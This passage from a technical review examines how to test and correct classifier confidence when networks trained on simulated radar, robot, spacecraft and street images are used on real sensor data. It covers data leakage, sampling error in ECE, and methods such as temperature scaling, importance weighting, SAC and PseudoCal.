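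Their later paper on combining simulators used an improved version of this method to compare MOCEM with Salsa. With the same 3D models and materials, Camus and colleagues reached 81% on MSTAR after training on MOCEM's images, 86% with Salsa's and 88% with both. The networks most often confused two similar tanks, the T-72 and the T-62, and classified a fifth of the T-72 images as T-62s. A well-calibrated classifier would have low confidence on many of these images, but the paper doesn't report confidence.

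In the 2026 Salsa study, Camus and colleagues tested how the simulated ground affects accuracy on the measured images of MSTAR. Accuracy was 78% when the simulation left out the bounces between vehicle and ground, 79% with perfectly flat ground, and between 82% and 86% with the nine rough surfaces. The study also has a simulated test set, with a new elevation, newly generated ground and small adversarial changes meant to imitate the gap between simulated and measured images. Networks trained on all the rough surfaces averaged 94% on this set and 87% on MSTAR, so even a deliberately hardened simulated test overestimated accuracy on measured images by about 7 points.

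The three studies show that better simulation and training can recover much of the lost accuracy. They did not measure calibration, so they do not show whether it improves too.

### Tuning on the test images

Test images can influence a classifier without entering its training set, a problem known as data leakage. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions, tries each on the measured test images and publishes the best. Part of that version's lead is luck with those images, so its score is too high an estimate for new ones. Likewise, if a developer tries several confidence corrections and keeps the one with the lowest ECE on the test set, that ECE is too low an estimate for new images.

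A single simulation setting can make a large difference. In the 2022 study, a plain network trained on shifted MOCEM images scored 26% on MSTAR when the simulated ground was very dark, and 43% when it was about as bright as MSTAR's real ground. A developer with no measured images wouldn't know which brightness to choose. The full method avoids the choice by varying the brightness at random.

The Salsa study contains a milder leak. Camus and colleagues chose the density of simulated rays partly based on accuracy on MSTAR, which is also their test set. This probably had little effect on their results, because accuracy hardly changed over a hundredfold range of densities.

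Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such choices on a larger scale in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* They trained over 80,000 networks on labelled medical scans from one source, such as a group of hospitals, and adapted them to unlabelled scans from another. Choosing a network using labels from the new source gave an accuracy 6.4 points higher on average, and up to 10.6 points higher, than the best choice made by any label-free rule. The loss in accuracy from having no labels is even larger, because the researchers needed labels to find out which label-free rule was best.

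Tuning with test labels can also change which methods seem to work. *SKADA-Bench* (2024) compares methods for adapting a classifier to new data. Eleven of them ranked above a classifier with no adaptation when their settings were chosen using labels from the new data, but only nine did when the settings were chosen realistically, without those labels.

Information about the test set can also leak into training through the simulator. *Impact of Data Synthesis Strategies for the Classification of Craniosynostosis* (2023) trained networks on artificial skull shapes to classify skull deformities in infants. It built its shape generators from only half of the clinical data, because generators built from all of it would have carried statistics of the test cases into training. Adjusting a 3D model of a tank to match photographs in the test set causes a similar leak.

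A developer can choose settings without the measured test images in several ways. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024), which uses SAMPLE, sets its parameters with no measured data. If a developer relies on simulated images for this, some should come from a different simulator, because *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) warns that testing on data from the generator that produced the training data gives a biased estimate. But two radar simulators that use the same 3D models would still share the errors in those models. A developer can imitate such errors by moving the corners of a model's facets at random, as *SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures* does.

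Developers can also choose settings using labelled images that resemble neither the training set nor the test set. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes such a set, which the organisers of VisDA, a contest on moving from simulated to real images, released solely for this purpose. A radar developer could use measured images of vehicles that are not in the test set.

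The best protection is a blind test, in which the developers never see the test images. Camus and colleagues report one with different vehicles and a different radar. They say the results were similar to those on MSTAR but give no figures.

When a blind test is impossible, the developer can at least record what each measured image was for. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) did this for 235 driving studies, separating real-world data used to build a method from data used to evaluate it. A developer who tuned on test images can estimate how much this could have raised the score. In *SynGallery*, Bartkowiak et al. (2026) chose two settings of a painting-recognition system by cross-validation on its 148 test queries, then searched for the settings that scored highest on all 148. The highest score was never more than 0.33 points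 above the cross-validated one.

### Images of the same vehicle

Two radar images of the same tank from neighbouring angles show the same equipment and surrounding ground, and many of the same reflections. If the classifier is wrong about one with 95% confidence, it is likely to be wrong about the other too. A hundred such images therefore contain less information than images of a hundred different tanks.

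Using only measured images, Camus and colleagues showed how much the individual vehicle matters. They trained networks on one T-72 and one BMP-2, along with MSTAR's other vehicle types. Accuracy was 93% on the same T-72 and 72% on different ones. For the BMP-2, it fell from 80% to 68%. They compared only two vehicle types this way, but the drops are large for a test with no simulated images.

The tester should therefore keep all images of a given vehicle in the same set, as Xiong and colleagues did with each patient's brain scans. The usual MSTAR split has the same vehicles in both the training and test images, so a temperature fitted on the 17-degree images and tested on the 15-degree ones would look better than it is.

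Error margins should also account for several images showing the same vehicle. One way is to draw vehicles at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the sample has as many vehicles as the test set. The tester then calculates accuracy and ECE from all the images of the drawn vehicles, repeats the draw and the calculation a thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If many of the vehicles came from one flight or site, the tester should draw whole flights or sites instead.

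This can widen the margins considerably. In the 2022 study, accuracy on MSTAR's 3,203 test images was 75%, with a margin of about ±1.5 points if every image is independent. But accuracy ranged from 48% on the BRDM-2 to 96% on the 2S1. Treating the ten vehicle types as the independent units gives a margin of about ±10 points, which is a better guide to how the method would do on ten other vehicle types.

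Public data limit what a tester can do about this. *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR*, by Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio, adds the remaining public MSTAR images to SAMPLE, which has only one vehicle of each type. But MSTAR has variants of only two of its ten usual types.

### Sampling error in accuracy and ECE

Even with independent images, a small test set gives imprecise results. For an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ images, the 95% margin is approximately

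$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With SAMPLE's 539 test images and an accuracy of 70%, the 95% margin of error on accuracy is ±4 points. For a confidence group of 50 images with the same accuracy, it is ±13 points. If the average confidence in that group is 80%, the 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy could easily be due to chance.

Gaps that arise by chance also push ECE upward, because the formula counts every gap as positive. In a group of 36 images with a true accuracy of 70%, the measured accuracy will typically be about 6 points above or below that. If all 15 groups were like this, a perfectly calibrated classifier would show an ECE of about 6 points.

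*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) confirmed this bias by simulating the results of perfectly calibrated classifiers. It also found that a test with fewer than 500 images reliably detects miscalibration only above 10%, and that detecting miscalibration of 2% takes more than 10,000 images. The paper squares the gaps before averaging, so its percentages are not exactly the ECE used here. The bias can lead a developer to choose the wrong correction. Choosing by the usual ECE gave the best of three corrections for only three of ten photograph classifiers, while choosing by a less biased measure gave it for seven.

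A side-by-side comparison can go wrong for the same reason. Simulated images are easy to produce, so a tester might use 20,000 of them and only 539 measured ones. ECE would then be higher on the measured images even if the classifier were perfectly calibrated on both. The tester should also calculate ECE on random samples of 539 simulated images.

The tester can also work out how much ECE to expect from chance. For each measured test image, a program marks the prediction right with a probability equal to its confidence, then calculates ECE from these random results. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range of ECEs that a calibrated classifier would show on a test of that size. An ECE well above this range is evidence of miscalibration, though the true range is wider when several images show the same vehicle.

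Roelofs and colleagues recommend confidence groups with equal numbers of images, because groups that span equal ranges of confidence put most of a confident network's predictions in the top group and leave the others nearly empty. With too few groups, overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a group, and with too many, noise hides the miscalibration. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, derives the largest useful number of groups for forecasts of a continuous quantity. This number grows with the square of the sample size, so a tenth as many test cases supports only a hundredth as many groups. The same trade-off applies to vehicle classes, although the exact numbers don't.

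Other estimates can supplement the usual ECE. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) fit a correction on part of the test data and measure how much it improves predictions on the rest. Their estimate doesn't exceed the true calibration error on average, whereas the usual ECE tends to be too high. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives an error margin for a squared version of ECE.

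### Images the system left unlabelled

Some systems label only the images or regions where their confidence is highest, and an ECE calculated on those labels leaves out the rest. Suppose a system examines 1,000 images of vehicles, labels 300 of them at 90% confidence and gets 270 right. Its ECE is zero, although it left 700 unlabelled. A correction can lower ECE just by making a system label fewer images or regions, as happened with a detector described in the next section. The tester should therefore report how many vehicles the system labelled, and compare corrections on the same images.

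### What a report should contain

- The source of the 3D models, and whether anyone adjusted them to the vehicles in the test.
- The number of images, vehicles and collections in each set, and what each measured image was used for.
- How the developer chose every setting, and whether anyone had seen the measured test results by then.
- Accuracy, average confidence and ECE on simulated and measured test images, before and after each correction.
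- A reliability diagram for the measured images, with the number of images in each group and the rule for forming groups.
- The ECE that a perfectly calibrated classifier would show on a test of the same size.
- Error margins from resampling whole vehicles or collections, and separate results for each vehicle type.
- The share of vehicles the system labelled, and the error rate above the confidence threshold its users will apply.

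## Fitting the correction on simulated images alone

A developer without labelled measured images can still fit a temperature, or a cut-off for prediction sets, on held-out simulated images and use it unchanged on the real sensor. There appears to be no published test of this for radar images of vehicles. Camus and colleagues train only on simulated images and test on SAMPLE and MSTAR, but they report accuracy, not ECE.

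The available evidence, from a rescue robot, a model spacecraft and street scenes, is mixed. In the most detailed study, the same correction worked well for one network and badly for another.

### A rescue robot's terrain classifier

In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues (2026) examined two networks that a four-legged robot uses to recognise what is in front of it. ("SAR" here stands for search and rescue, not radar.) They had 1,240 colour images of one disaster arena: 505 rendered by the simulator IsaacSim and 735 photographs of a physical version of the arena. They fitted each correction on 104 simulated images and tested it on 52 other simulated images and 72 photographs.

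The study tests whether a correction carries over from simulated images to photographs. It doesn't report that either network was trained on simulated images alone, so it doesn't quite match the case of a target classifier that has never seen a measured image.

One of the networks, a brain-inspired design called BCPNN, sorts small square patches of the image into ground, grass, gravel or wood. It must label every patch, much as a target classifier must label every region it receives. It was right on 60.4% of the simulated patches and 58.1% of the photographed ones, with ECEs of 38.5 and 40.3 percentage points. Its accuracy was below its confidence throughout, so its average confidence must have been about 98% or 99% on both.

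The other network, a version of the widely used YOLO detector, labels individual pixels. The table gives the ECE of both networks in percentage points, with every correction fitted on simulated images.

| Correction | Classifier, simulated | Classifier, photographs | YOLO, simulated | YOLO, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 40.3 | 44.8 | 3.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.5 | 6.7 | 20.1 | 64.2 |
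| Platt scaling | 4.6 | 7.3 | 30.1 | 24.5 |
| Isotonic regression | 4.4 | 7.1 | 30.1 | 24.8 |

For the terrain classifier, all three corrections removed more than four fifths of the calibration error on photographs. The fitted temperature was very high, at 12.01, but it suited the photographs almost as well as the simulated images because the classifier was about equally overconfident on both. Before correction, its ECE was only 1.8 points higher on photographs. The correction mostly fixed overconfidence that came from the network itself, which could be measured as well on simulated images as on photographs. The result is therefore little guide to how well the corrections would work on a classifier that is overconfident only on real images.

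Argüello Ron and colleagues emphasise isotonic regression, but temperature scaling did equally well on photographs, and the error margins of the two overlap. They fitted a separate isotonic curve for each class. Unlike temperature scaling, this can change which class scores highest, and it raised accuracy on photographs from 58.1% to 66.7%. Platt scaling, also fitted class by class, raised it to 65.0%.

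The overall figures also don't show differences between classes. When the researchers measured the calibration of each class's probability separately, the error for ground rose from 25.3 points on simulated images to 32.4 on photographs while the error for wood fell slightly, and a single temperature can't correct two classes in opposite directions.

The small differences are uncertain because there were few photographs. The 11,413 test patches came from only 72 photographs, and patches from the same photograph share lighting and terrain. When Argüello Ron and colleagues resampled individual patches, the 95% interval for the 1.8-point rise in ECE ran from 0.5 to 3.2 points. When they resampled whole photographs, it ran from −2.2 to 5.9 points, so the classifier's calibration may not have worsened on photographs. This uncertainty matters for the differences among the three corrections, but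 not for the drop from 40.3 points to about 7, which is much larger.

### Why temperature scaling ruined the YOLO network

YOLO leaves a pixel unlabelled when its confidence falls below a threshold, so Argüello Ron and colleagues could score it only on pixels that it had labelled and that really showed grass, gravel or wood. It was right on 54.0% of these pixels in the simulated images and 98.5% in the photographs. Its uncorrected ECE was 44.8 points on the simulated images and 3.5 on the photographs, so it looked far better calibrated on real images.

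But YOLO had labelled only 1.0% of the pixels in the photographs, compared with 6.0% in the simulated images, and about 0.3% of the total were scored. The low ECE was measured on a few easy pixels on which the network was certain and correct, so it is no evidence that the network would have been well calibrated on the rest of the scene.

The temperature was fitted on simulated images, whose pixels are very different from those of the photographs. YOLO was often confident and wrong on the simulated images, which the log loss penalises heavily, so the fitted temperature was 18.96. Applying it to the photographs flattened predictions that needed no correction. Accuracy stayed at 98.5%, but average confidence fell to about 34%, and the gap between them is the new ECE of 64.2 points.

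A made-up pixel shows how strong the flattening is. Suppose the network chooses among nine classes, and the raw score of the correct one is 27 higher than each of the others. Softmax gives it a probability of practically 100%. Dividing the scores by 18.96 shrinks the lead from 27 to 1.42, and the probability becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + 8e^{-1.42}} \approx 0.34$$

In a system that accepts labels above 90% confidence and sends the rest to a person, most of YOLO's correct labels would now go to the person.

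Platt scaling and isotonic regression raised the ECE on photographs less, to about 25 points. These failures would have been hard to predict from the simulated images, where temperature scaling more than halved YOLO's ECE, from 44.8 to 20.1 points. A developer without labelled photographs would probably have kept it. The remaining 20 points may have been a sign that a single temperature could not describe this network's errors.

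A target recognition system could fail in the same way if its detector passes only its highest-confidence regions to the classifier. Those regions may be easier or harder to classify in measured images than in simulated ones, and a temperature fitted on the simulated regions would then be wrong even if the classifier had not changed.

### The terrain classifier's prediction sets

Argüello Ron and colleagues also built prediction sets for the terrain classifier, again with a cut-off fitted on simulated images. They used adaptive prediction sets, a variant of split conformal prediction. This method ranks the classes from most to least probable and gives each calibration patch a score equal to the total probability of the true class and every class ranked above it. For a new patch, the set contains the classes whose running total is within the cut-off.

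Fitting the correction on simulated images alone failed for a reason unrelated to simulation. The classifier usually puts almost all its probability on one class, so the score, which sums the probabilities from the top-ranked class down to the true class, is close to 1 wherever the true class ranks. On 87% of the simulated calibration patches, it was within a ten-millionth of 1. The cut-off was therefore 1 at all three coverage targets (95%, 90% and 80%). Every set contained all five of the network's outputs (the four terrains and a background class), which made the sets useless despite 100% coverage on both simulated images and photographs.

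Giving more weight to simulated patches that resembled the photographs changed nothing, because nearly all the scores were the same. The weights would have been doubtful anyway, because few simulated images resembled the photographs. A simple program could tell the two apart almost perfectly using only their average colours and how much those colours varied.

Softening the probabilities with the temperature of 12.01 before building the sets helped somewhat. At a 90% target, coverage was 86.2% on simulated images and 93.0% on photographs, and the sets held about four of the five classes on average. At an 80% target, coverage was about 79% on both, with 2.5 or 2.6 classes per set. At 95%, every set still contained all five classes. Coverage on simulated images fell short of the 90% target even though the guarantee should roughly hold there. One likely reason is that the calibration patches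 came from only 104 images, so they were far from independent.

Only adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts its sets after each prediction, came close to all three targets. With a 90% target and the study's step size, it lowers its working error rate by 0.9 percentage points each time a set misses the true class, which makes later sets larger, and raises the rate by 0.1 points each time a set includes the true class. Coverage on photographs was 95.7%, 90.7% and 80.6% for the three targets, and the sets held an average of 4.2, 3.5 and 2.5 classes.

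The paper recommends this method for deployment, but each adjustment requires the true class of the patch that the network has just classified. Neither a robot in a collapsed building nor a radar operator looking at an unidentified vehicle has that information. The result shows what a stream of labelled real images can do, so it doesn't support fitting the correction on simulated images alone.

### Error regions for a spacecraft's pose

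Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, ran a similar test with a network that must generalise from simulated images to real ones. The network estimates a spacecraft's pose (its position and orientation relative to the camera) rather than a class, so Dolgov measured the coverage of error regions instead of ECE.

The images come from SPEED+, a public dataset with about 60,000 labelled simulated images of a satellite called Tango and about 9,500 real images of a mockup in a laboratory. Of the real images, 6,740 show the mockup in diffuse light, like sunlight reflected from the Earth, and 2,791 show it under a lamp that imitates direct sun. The simulated and real images cover the same range of distances, so the real ones are harder because of how they look. The renderer uses a quick formula for shading and does not reproduce the sharp highlights, hard shadows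 and saturated pixels that foil and metal produce in strong light.

Dolgov trained on 28,000 of the simulated images and used no real ones for training or for choosing settings. Dolgov started with a network pretrained on everyday photographs and either froze it and trained only a small new output network, or trained its last stage as well. In each case, the training images were either unaltered or augmented with random changes in brightness and contrast, blur, noise, artificial glare and small erased patches. Dolgov trained each of the four combinations three times from different random starts.

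Dolgov built a 90% region for orientation by measuring each network's angular errors on 1,000 new simulated images. The 901st smallest error became the half-width of a cone around every later estimate, and the cone should contain the true orientation nine times in ten. The table gives the range over the three runs.

| Trained part | Augmentation | Half-width of cone | Coverage, simulated | Coverage, diffuse light | Coverage, direct lamp |
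|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | No | 124–132° | 89–90% | 64–71% | 53–59% |
| Output only | Yes | 136–138° | 89–91% | 75–76% | 70–71% |
| Last stage too | No | 26–31° | 89–90% | 21–27% | 9–13% |
| Last stage too | Yes | 28–33° | 91% | 33–38% | 13–15% |

Every network's coverage was close to 90% on new simulated images and lower on real ones. For the networks with a trained last stage, the cone missed the true orientation in about seven-eighths or more of the real images taken under the lamp. Coverage was no better for position. Without augmentation, the 90% regions of those networks contained the true position in 33–35% of the real images in diffuse light and 14–18% of those under the lamp.

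The networks with the lowest coverage were also the most accurate. Without augmentation, training the last stage cut the average orientation error from 59° to 18° on simulated images and from 114° to 88° under the lamp. (Random guessing gives about 126°.) The width of the cone depends only on the simulated errors, so it shrank by about three quarters, while the error under the lamp fell by only about a quarter. A developer who keeps improving a network on simulated images could therefore make its uncertainty estimates less realistic even as its accuracy on real images improves.

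The frozen networks had better coverage only because their cones were so wide that they contained 42% to 56% of all possible orientations. The unaugmented networks with a trained last stage would reach 90% coverage under the lamp only if their cones were widened to about 160°, at which point they would contain 78% of all orientations and be almost useless to a navigator.

Augmentation helped mainly with the kind of light it imitated. In the networks with a trained last stage, it lowered the average error in diffuse light from 67° to 57°, reduced the error in every run, and raised coverage by about 11 points. Under the lamp, the change in error was smaller than the variation between runs, and coverage rose by only about 4 points. Dolgov argues that random brightness and soft glare resemble gentle changes in lighting, while the lamp produces hard edges and saturation that the augmentation did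 not include. This explanation is incomplete, because in the frozen networks augmentation reduced the error more under the lamp than in diffuse light. Removing the blur, noise and glare was inconclusive, because the effects were about as large as the difference from retraining on another computer.

If the explanation is right, varying the brightness of the ground in simulated radar images may prepare a classifier for unfamiliar ground, but can't prepare it for a winch that is missing from the 3D model.

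Average coverage also hid large differences by distance. For the same unaugmented networks, the region for position covered 93% of the nearest fifth of simulated targets and 81% of the farthest fifth. Under the lamp, it covered 58% of the nearest fifth and 0.1% of the farthest. A similar breakdown by viewing angle or vehicle type would be useful for radar.

### A stronger spacecraft network

Dolgov calls this network a diagnostic baseline, too inaccurate to navigate with, so a better one might keep its coverage. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, used a more accurate method on the same dataset. Their network finds 11 known points on the spacecraft and puts a disk around each. A disk is larger when the network is less confident about that point, and a cut-off fitted on held-out simulated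 images sets the overall scale. The error region is the set of poses that would place every point inside its disk.

| Target coverage | Actual coverage, diffuse light | Actual coverage, direct lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.6% | 96.8% |
| 90% | 80.4% | 66.0% |
| 80% | 31.2% | 10.6% |
| 70% | 10.4% | 1.5% |

At the 90% target, the shortfall was smaller than in Dolgov's study, but coverage fell far short of the lower targets. The network may have made very large errors on a few simulated images and tiny errors on most of the others. That would make the 95% cut-off very generous, but the 80% and 70% cut-offs too strict for real images, on which ordinary errors are larger. If coverage had been tested only at 95%, the correction would have seemed to carry over perfectly.

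Some of these failures are visible. When no pose fits all the disks, the region is empty and the user knows not to trust the estimate. At the 90% target, this happened in 11.6% of the images in diffuse light and 15.9% of those under the lamp. In another 8.0% and 18.1%, the region looked normal but didn't contain the true pose. Chenni and colleagues call these failures silent, and at the 80% target they occurred in more than 40% of the images in each kind of light.

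### Car detectors trained on rendered streets

Temperature scaling has also been tested directly on a detector that did learn from simulated images alone. *Cal-DETR* (2023), which proposes a way to calibrate detectors during training, includes a car detector trained on 8,000 rendered street scenes, with the temperature fitted on other rendered scenes. On real street photographs, temperature scaling raised the detector's calibration error from 7.3 to 10.5 points, measured by a version of ECE that compares confidence with the share of predicted boxes that are right.

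Temperature scaling also raised the error on rendered test scenes, from 10.3 to 15.7 points, so the rendered images may not be the cause. In another experiment in the same paper, the detector was trained on real photographs, and the temperature was fitted on photographs from the same collection as one of the test sets. The error on that test set rose from 11.7 to 24.5 points. So temperature scaling can fail on a detector even when the calibration and test images match.

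Pathiraja, Gunawardhana and Khan (2023), in *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection*, found much the same with a different detector trained on the same rendered scenes. Its error on real street photographs was 9.5 points before correction. Some columns in the paper's results table seem to be swapped, but even the lowest of the four errors listed after temperature scaling is 14.7 points, so the correction increased the error. They suggest that a single temperature can't suit a detector that makes predictions from several maps of the image at once. A target classifier that receives one region at a time doesn't have this problem, so the detector results are weaker evidence about it than the terrain classifier's results are.

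### Images from text-to-image generators

Training on generated images doesn't always produce a badly calibrated network. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) tested networks trained on images generated from text prompts. They measured ECE on real photographs without fitting a correction. Classifiers trained directly on labelled generated images were worse calibrated than those trained on photographs. But a version of CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions, had an ECE of 16 points after training on 371 million generated images, compared with 14 after training on as many real ones. Its accuracy was 55% after training on generated images and 66% after training on real ones, so its confidence had fallen roughly in line with its accuracy.

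Another network in the benchmark, SynCLR, was also about as well calibrated as its counterparts trained on photographs, but its final layer was trained on real labelled photographs, so it was not trained on generated images alone. Singh and colleagues think the generated pictures worked well because the generator was trained on photographs from the web, which resemble the test images. A radar simulator calculates its images from physics and a 3D model, without training on real images.

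Generated images have also worked for fitting the correction, and can be better for this than real images taken in the wrong conditions. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) tests networks that label every pixel of a street scene, in conditions that differ from their training photographs. It fitted temperatures on generated scenes covering 28 places, seasons and kinds of weather, such as Cairo, fog and night, with 64 images of each. On real images from changed conditions, these temperatures gave clearly better calibration than ones fitted on ordinary street photographs. Fitting on all 28 together worked about as well as fitting only on scenes that matched the test.

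The nearest equivalent in radar is the hardened simulated test set from the Salsa study. A developer could fit a temperature on images like these instead of ordinary simulated ones. The temperature would probably still be too low, because the networks in that study were about 7 points more accurate on the hardened set than on MSTAR. Unless a classifier calibrated on the hardened set became less confident on MSTAR's measured images, its ECE on them would be at least 7 points.

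## Correcting confidence with unlabelled measured images

A radar flown over a military exercise may record thousands of vehicles that nobody has labelled. Developers can use these images to see what the real sensor's images look like and how confident the classifier is on them, but not to measure how often it is right. Several methods use this information to choose a better temperature than ordinary simulated images would give. Each method replaces the missing labels with an assumption that a developer can't check directly without labels.

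Unlabelled images can also help train the classifier, an approach called unsupervised domain adaptation. One such method, CDAN, trains a network to produce features from which a second network can't distinguish simulated images from measured ones. Adaptation usually raises accuracy but doesn't correct confidence. *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020) found that adapted classifiers were more accurate than unadapted ones on photographs and drawings of everyday objects, but had a higher ECE. Most of the classifiers in the experiments below are adapted.

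### Importance weighting

Importance weighting counts some simulated calibration images more than others, so that the set as a whole resembles the measured images. The weight of an image $x$ is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{measured}}(x)}{p_{\text{simulated}}(x)}$$

In an earlier example, a classifier reports 90% confidence on both side views and head-on views. It gets all the side views right, but only 80% of the head-on views. Half of the simulated images were side views, but only a tenth of the measured ones were. Side views therefore get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and head-on views 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. With these weights, the accuracy on simulated images is 82%, the same as on measured images.

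Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, derive the general rule. The chance of drawing a particular image and label is the chance of the image times the chance of the label given the image. Under covariate shift, the second factor is the same for simulated and measured images, so it cancels when one divides the two distributions. For any calibration loss $\ell$, such as the log loss at temperature $T$,

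$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{measured}}[\ell(x,y;T)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{simulated}}[w(x)\,\ell(x,y;T)]$$

The right-hand side needs labels only for simulated images.

Nobody knows the two probabilities in $w(x)$ for a real image, so the developer estimates their ratio. This takes a domain classifier, a second classifier that learns to tell simulated images from measured ones, using equal numbers of each. If it gives an image a probability $d(x)$ of being measured, the estimated weight is

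$$\hat{w}(x) = \frac{d(x)}{1-d(x)}$$

A simulated image with $d(x)$ = 80% gets a weight of 4, and one with 20% gets 0.25.

Two methods use these weights to fit a temperature. CPCS, from *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020), minimises a weighted Brier score, which is the squared difference between the classifier's probabilities and the true labels (1 for the right class and 0 for the others). Wang and colleagues object that the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, and their method, TransCal, minimises a weighted ECE instead.

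Importance weighting works well when the weights are exact. Pampari and Ermon trained a classifier on two kinds of small photograph in a ratio of 1 to 4 and tested it on the same kinds at 4 to 1, so they could calculate the true weights. ECE was 12.4 points with ordinary temperature scaling, 3.0 with weighting and 2.7 with a temperature fitted on test labels. This is an easy case, because only the proportions changed. When they added enough noise to the true weights, calibration became worse than with no correction.

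Estimated weights gave mixed results on photographs of office objects. For a classifier trained on webcam pictures and tested on product pictures, expected calibration error (ECE) was 13.6 points with ordinary temperature scaling and 3.9 with weighting. In the opposite direction, weighting raised ECE from 4.5 points to 8.1.

### When simulated and measured images are easy to tell apart

The weighting formula requires every kind of measured image to occur among the simulated ones. If no simulated truck has a winch, no set of weights can show how the classifier behaves on trucks with winches.

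Weighting also becomes unreliable when the domain classifier is almost always right, because a few images can then carry most of the weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 1,000 simulated calibration images. The domain classifier gives 995 of them a 0.1% chance of being measured and the other five a 50% chance. The 995 images get a weight of about 0.001 each and the five a weight of 1, so the five carry 83% of the total. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, gives about seven images. A temperature fitted on so few images depends mostly on chance. The five may also be unusual simulated images rather than realistic ones.

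If no simulated image looks real, every weight is tiny, and the differences among them come mostly from errors in the domain classifier. This was nearly the case for the rescue robot, where a simple program could separate simulated images from photographs almost perfectly.

Wang and colleagues prove that the average squared error in the weights is at most $(M+1)^4$ times the average squared error in the domain classifier's probabilities, where $M$ is the largest possible weight. That factor is 625 for a largest weight of 4 and 100 million for a largest weight of 99. Large weights are dangerous because, in the worst case, small errors in the probabilities can become very large errors in the weights.

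TransCal therefore raises each weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a weight of 999 shrinks to about 32. With $\lambda = 0$, every weight is 1, so the unlabelled images have no effect. Shrinking the weights makes the estimate steadier but less representative of the measured images. TransCal also reduces random error by using quantities with known averages, such as the weights, which should average 1.

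TransCal chooses $\lambda$ and $T$ together to minimise the estimated ECE, so it can settle on weights that make the classifier look well calibrated even if those weights are inaccurate.

Computing the weights from a network's features instead of the image pixels helps, because adaptation makes the features of simulated and measured images overlap more. Pampari and Ermon point out that this reduces the difference but does not remove it. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also objects that the unlabelled images serve only to train the domain classifier, while the calibration itself still uses simulated images. Even after adaptation, a classifier is usually more accurate on simulated images than on measured ones.

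### Calibrating on degraded simulated images

In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) degrade the labelled simulated images until they are about as hard for the classifier as the measured ones seem to be. This method uses no weights.

Their method, surrogate adaptive calibration (SAC), starts with six copies of the calibration set. One is unchanged, and the other five are pixelated at increasing strengths. SAC fits a temperature $T_j$ on each copy and records the classifier's average confidence $\mu_j$ on it. It then computes the average confidence $\mu_{\text{measured}}$ on the unlabelled measured images and uses the temperature from the copy with the closest average:

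$$T = T_{j^*}, \qquad j^* = \arg\min_j |\mu_j - \mu_{\text{measured}}|$$

About 100 measured images are enough for this average, far fewer than a domain classifier needs.

A simpler version, surrogate temperature scaling (STS), pools all six copies and fits one temperature. It needs no measured images for the correction, so it could also be used in the situation described in the previous section, where the developer had only simulated images.

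SAC assumes that a classifier with the same average confidence on two sets of images is about equally overconfident on both. In the earlier invented example, average confidence fell from 97% on simulated images to 92% on measured ones, while accuracy fell from 97% to 60%. SAC would use a degraded set with 92% average confidence. If the classifier's accuracy on that set were 85%, the temperature would correct for 7 points of overconfidence, although the classifier is overconfident by 32 points on the measured images. SAC can therefore fail in the dangerous case where confidence hardly changes in response to the shift.

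Its assumption seems to hold better for some shifts than for others. Salvador and colleagues took a classifier trained on ordinary photographs and tested it on black-and-white sketches of the same 1,000 classes. ECE was 22.3 points without correction, 16.1 with ordinary temperature scaling, 15.9 with STS and 10.7 with SAC. TransCal raised it to 52.2. But on images of everyday objects in four styles, SAC raised the average ECE slightly, from 14.0 to 14.3 points, while TransCal lowered it to 11.3.

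### Blending pairs of measured images

*PseudoCal* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) builds a labelled calibration set from the measured images themselves. Simply labelling each image with the classifier's own prediction would not work, because every prediction would then count as correct. The fitted temperature would fall towards zero and push every confidence towards 100%. When Hu and colleagues tried this on a classifier with 34.3% accuracy, ECE rose to 65.7 points, which is what 100% confidence on every image would give.

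PseudoCal creates errors by blending images. It takes two measured images $x_i$ and $x_j$ with different predicted classes and mixes their pixels:

$$x_{\text{blend}} = 0.65\,x_i + 0.35\,x_j$$

The blend is labelled with the predicted class of the dominant image, $x_i$. Suppose the classifier predicts T-72 for $x_i$ and T-62 for the other image. PseudoCal labels the blend T-72 and counts the classifier's prediction on the blend as correct only if it is also T-72. It then fits a temperature on many such blends in the usual way.

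PseudoCal relies on the idea that a classifier's errors mostly occur near the boundary between two classes. Blending easily changes the classifier's answer for an image near the boundary but seldom for one far from it. PseudoCal therefore assumes that the classifier errs on the blends about as often, and with about the same confidence, as it does on the measured images. This needs to hold only for the whole set, not for each image. When Hu and colleagues compared each blend with its dominant image, the classifier was right on both or wrong on both in only 61% to 66% of cases.

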